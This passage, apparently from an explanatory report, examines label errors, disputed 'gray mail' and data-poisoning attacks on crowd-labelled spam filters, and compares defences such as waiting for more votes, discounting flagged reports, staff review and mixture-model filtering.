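| An honest person made a mistake | 51,500 |
| An honest person corrected the filter's mistake | 8,000 |
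| Somebody lied | 1,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the disputed labels are malicious. An operator who rejected every disputed label would remove far more wrong labels than right ones, but would also lose all the correct labels on messages the filter had misjudged.

Honest mistakes can look coordinated. Graham-Cumming (2006) reported in *SpamOrHam* that several voters marked the same legitimate e-cards and US Airways marketing email as spam, while many judged a fraudulent PayPal message genuine. An operator who saw a cluster of votes calling the PayPal message genuine might reasonably suspect that its sender had cast them.

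Keeping honest users' labelling mistakes may do less harm than trying to remove them. Cormack and Kołcz concluded that filters designed to tolerate label errors do almost as well with error-filled labels as the best filters do with clean ones. They disputed a 2008 finding that real users' mistakes damage filters more than random errors, attributing much of the reported damage to mistakes in the labels used for testing. Performance did depend on the filter's settings. The best filter was a support vector machine with strong regularisation, and a version with much weaker regularisation had an error rate of 5.4%. However, strong regularisation did not protect against Koh and colleagues' coordinated attacks.

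### Mail with no right answer

Some disagreements about what counts as spam come from differing preferences rather than mistakes. Yih, McCann and Kołcz, in *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (2007), studied "gray mail", messages that people could reasonably consider either spam or good. They cite an estimate that two-thirds of email users like to receive advertising from companies they have already dealt with, while one-third consider it spam. People also change their minds, and many who tire of a newsletter report it as spam instead of unsubscribing.

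Chang and colleagues measured how common gray mail was among 2.67 million messages that Hotmail's panel labelled in April and May 2007. They grouped nearly identical messages into campaigns and found 848,153 messages in campaigns of at least five messages. Only a third of these belonged to campaigns on which all voters agreed, and about a quarter belonged to campaigns that between 20% and 80% of voters called spam. At least 8% to 21% of all mail was therefore gray, depending on how much voters must disagree for a campaign to count as gray.

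A filter that treats everybody alike has to disappoint some of these people. Chang and colleagues calculated that even a perfect one, which followed the majority on every campaign, would be wrong about 1.54% of all the mail. (Their own figures imply a slightly higher rate. The campaigns with 20% to 80% spam votes would alone produce at least 43,000 errors, and 1.54% is only 41,068.)

They also tried treating the minority's votes as mistakes by giving every message in a campaign the majority's label before training. The filter barely improved. It seemed to improve much more when they also changed the labels in the test data, but only because the minority's complaints no longer counted as errors.

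Gray mail became a larger part of the problem as filters improved. Spam fell from 30% of the mail in Hotmail inboxes in 2006 to less than 3%, according to Microsoft's *Hotmail rolls out features to help deal with gray mail* (2012). A Hotmail manager quoted in The Register (2011) said 75% of what customers reported as spam was newsletters, offers and other mail they received because they had signed up on a legitimate website.

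This makes it easier for an attacker to mislabel marginal examples without being noticed. Suppose 1,000 honest people vote on a shop's newsletter, and 400 call it spam. A rival who wants the filter to block it needs only 201 false "spam" votes for a majority. Each false vote matches what 40% of honest voters said, and a 50% spam vote is not unusual for an email campaign. If the target were a bank statement that only 10 people in 1,000 called spam, the rival would need 981 false votes, and the jump from 1% to 50% would be easy to notice.

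Rejecting dissenting votes makes the attack on the newsletter worse. Once the rival's false votes make "spam" the majority label, an operator who discards minority votes loses all 600 honest "ham" votes and keeps all 201 false ones. Gray mail helps an attacker block a competitor's advertising or deliver spam that resembles a newsletter, but it doesn't help them deliver an obvious scam.

### Waiting, discounting and asking

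An operator can wait for more votes on a doubtful example instead of trusting or deleting it right away, as with the quarantine in Microsoft's feedback-loop patent. When many similar messages arrive, the system can send a few to the panel and use the retrained filter to judge the rest.

Waiting for more votes works well for honest mistakes but less well for gray mail. If 95% of honest voters would label a message correctly, a majority of five new votes is right 99.9% of the time. If voters split 60 to 40, a majority of five matches the larger side only 68% of the time, and reaching 98% takes about 100 votes. Holding a message also delays someone's mail, but an operator can avoid this by delivering the message and holding back only its label.

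Another option is to keep flagged examples but count them for less. The patent suggests this for old votes, to keep the filter current. If the service with a million reports counted each flagged report as a tenth of a report, the result would be:

| Treatment of flagged reports | Honest reports lost | Malicious reports left |
|---|---|---|
| Count fully | 0 | 1,000 |
| Count as one-tenth | 8,991 | 145 |
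| Delete | 9,990 | 50 |

Discounting saves only a little honest data overall. Its main advantage is that repeated corrections eventually take effect. In the supplier example, 20 rescued messages would lower the domain name's score only to about 0.89, but 200 would lower it to 0.50. If the filter deleted these messages instead, no number of them would lower the score. A persistent attacker benefits from discounting in the same way, so the operator still needs to limit how much each source can contribute.

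Staff could also review the flagged reports. At 30 seconds each, the 10,940 reports in the example would take 91 hours, and staff would find about one malicious report for every ten honest ones. Li and colleagues warn that such reviews can be slow and costly, and that they suit only data people can judge well. Graham-Cumming estimated that people mislabel up to 2% of messages in large collections. Reviewers are least useful on gray mail, because a stranger reading a newsletter can't tell whether the recipient asked for it.

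### Isolating the attack in its own group

A mixture model judges suspicious messages as a group. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks*, designed one for naive Bayes filters, which normally learn a single list of word frequencies for all spam. Their attacker sends messages full of ham-like words from an address known for spam, so the filter learns them as spam. The defence allows for two groups of spam, each with its own word frequencies:

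$$P(x\mid \text{spam})=\beta_1\prod_i\lambda_{i,1}^{x_i}+\beta_2\prod_i\lambda_{i,2}^{x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of times word $i$ appears in the message, $\lambda_{i,j}$ is the word's frequency in group $j$, and $\beta_j$ is that group's share of the spam. The method works as follows:

1. Start one group with the word frequencies of the existing spam and the other with frequencies typical of ham.
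2. Calculate how likely each spam-labelled message is to belong to each group.
3. Recalculate the groups' word frequencies from those results, and repeat until they settle.
4. Use two groups only if they fit the data enough better than one to justify the extra complexity.
5. Discard the group whose messages mostly look like ham.

For example, if "meeting" makes up 5% of the words in the ham-like group and 0.1% in the other, a message that contains it twice is 2,500 times as likely to come from the ham-like group as from the other, all else being equal.

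The researchers started with about 16,000 clean TREC messages and added up to 100,000 attack messages. When the filter had already trained on clean mail and the attack came during retraining, the defended filter stayed at around 90% accuracy. The ordinary filter's accuracy fell rapidly after more than 20,000 attack messages. When the attack was already in the first training set, the defence helped greatly against large attacks but made little difference against small ones.

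In these attacks, the attacker's 20,000 messages already made up more than half of the training data, and a group that large is easier to find than the 1% in the dictionary experiments. The method also assumes that the attacker poisons only the spam. It can still reject honest data, because genuine changes in spam may need their own group too. Miller and colleagues suggest distinguishing these changes from attacks by how closely each group resembles ham, but a new scam written like ordinary business mail could then be mistaken for an attack.

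Li and colleagues' later version allows for many groups and for an attacker who poisons both spam and ham. It can remove only the messages that fit the opposite label better, instead of discarding a whole group. When 6,000 ham messages were mislabelled as spam, it raised a support vector machine's accuracy from 75% to 93%, but wrongly removed 6.5% of the clean mail.
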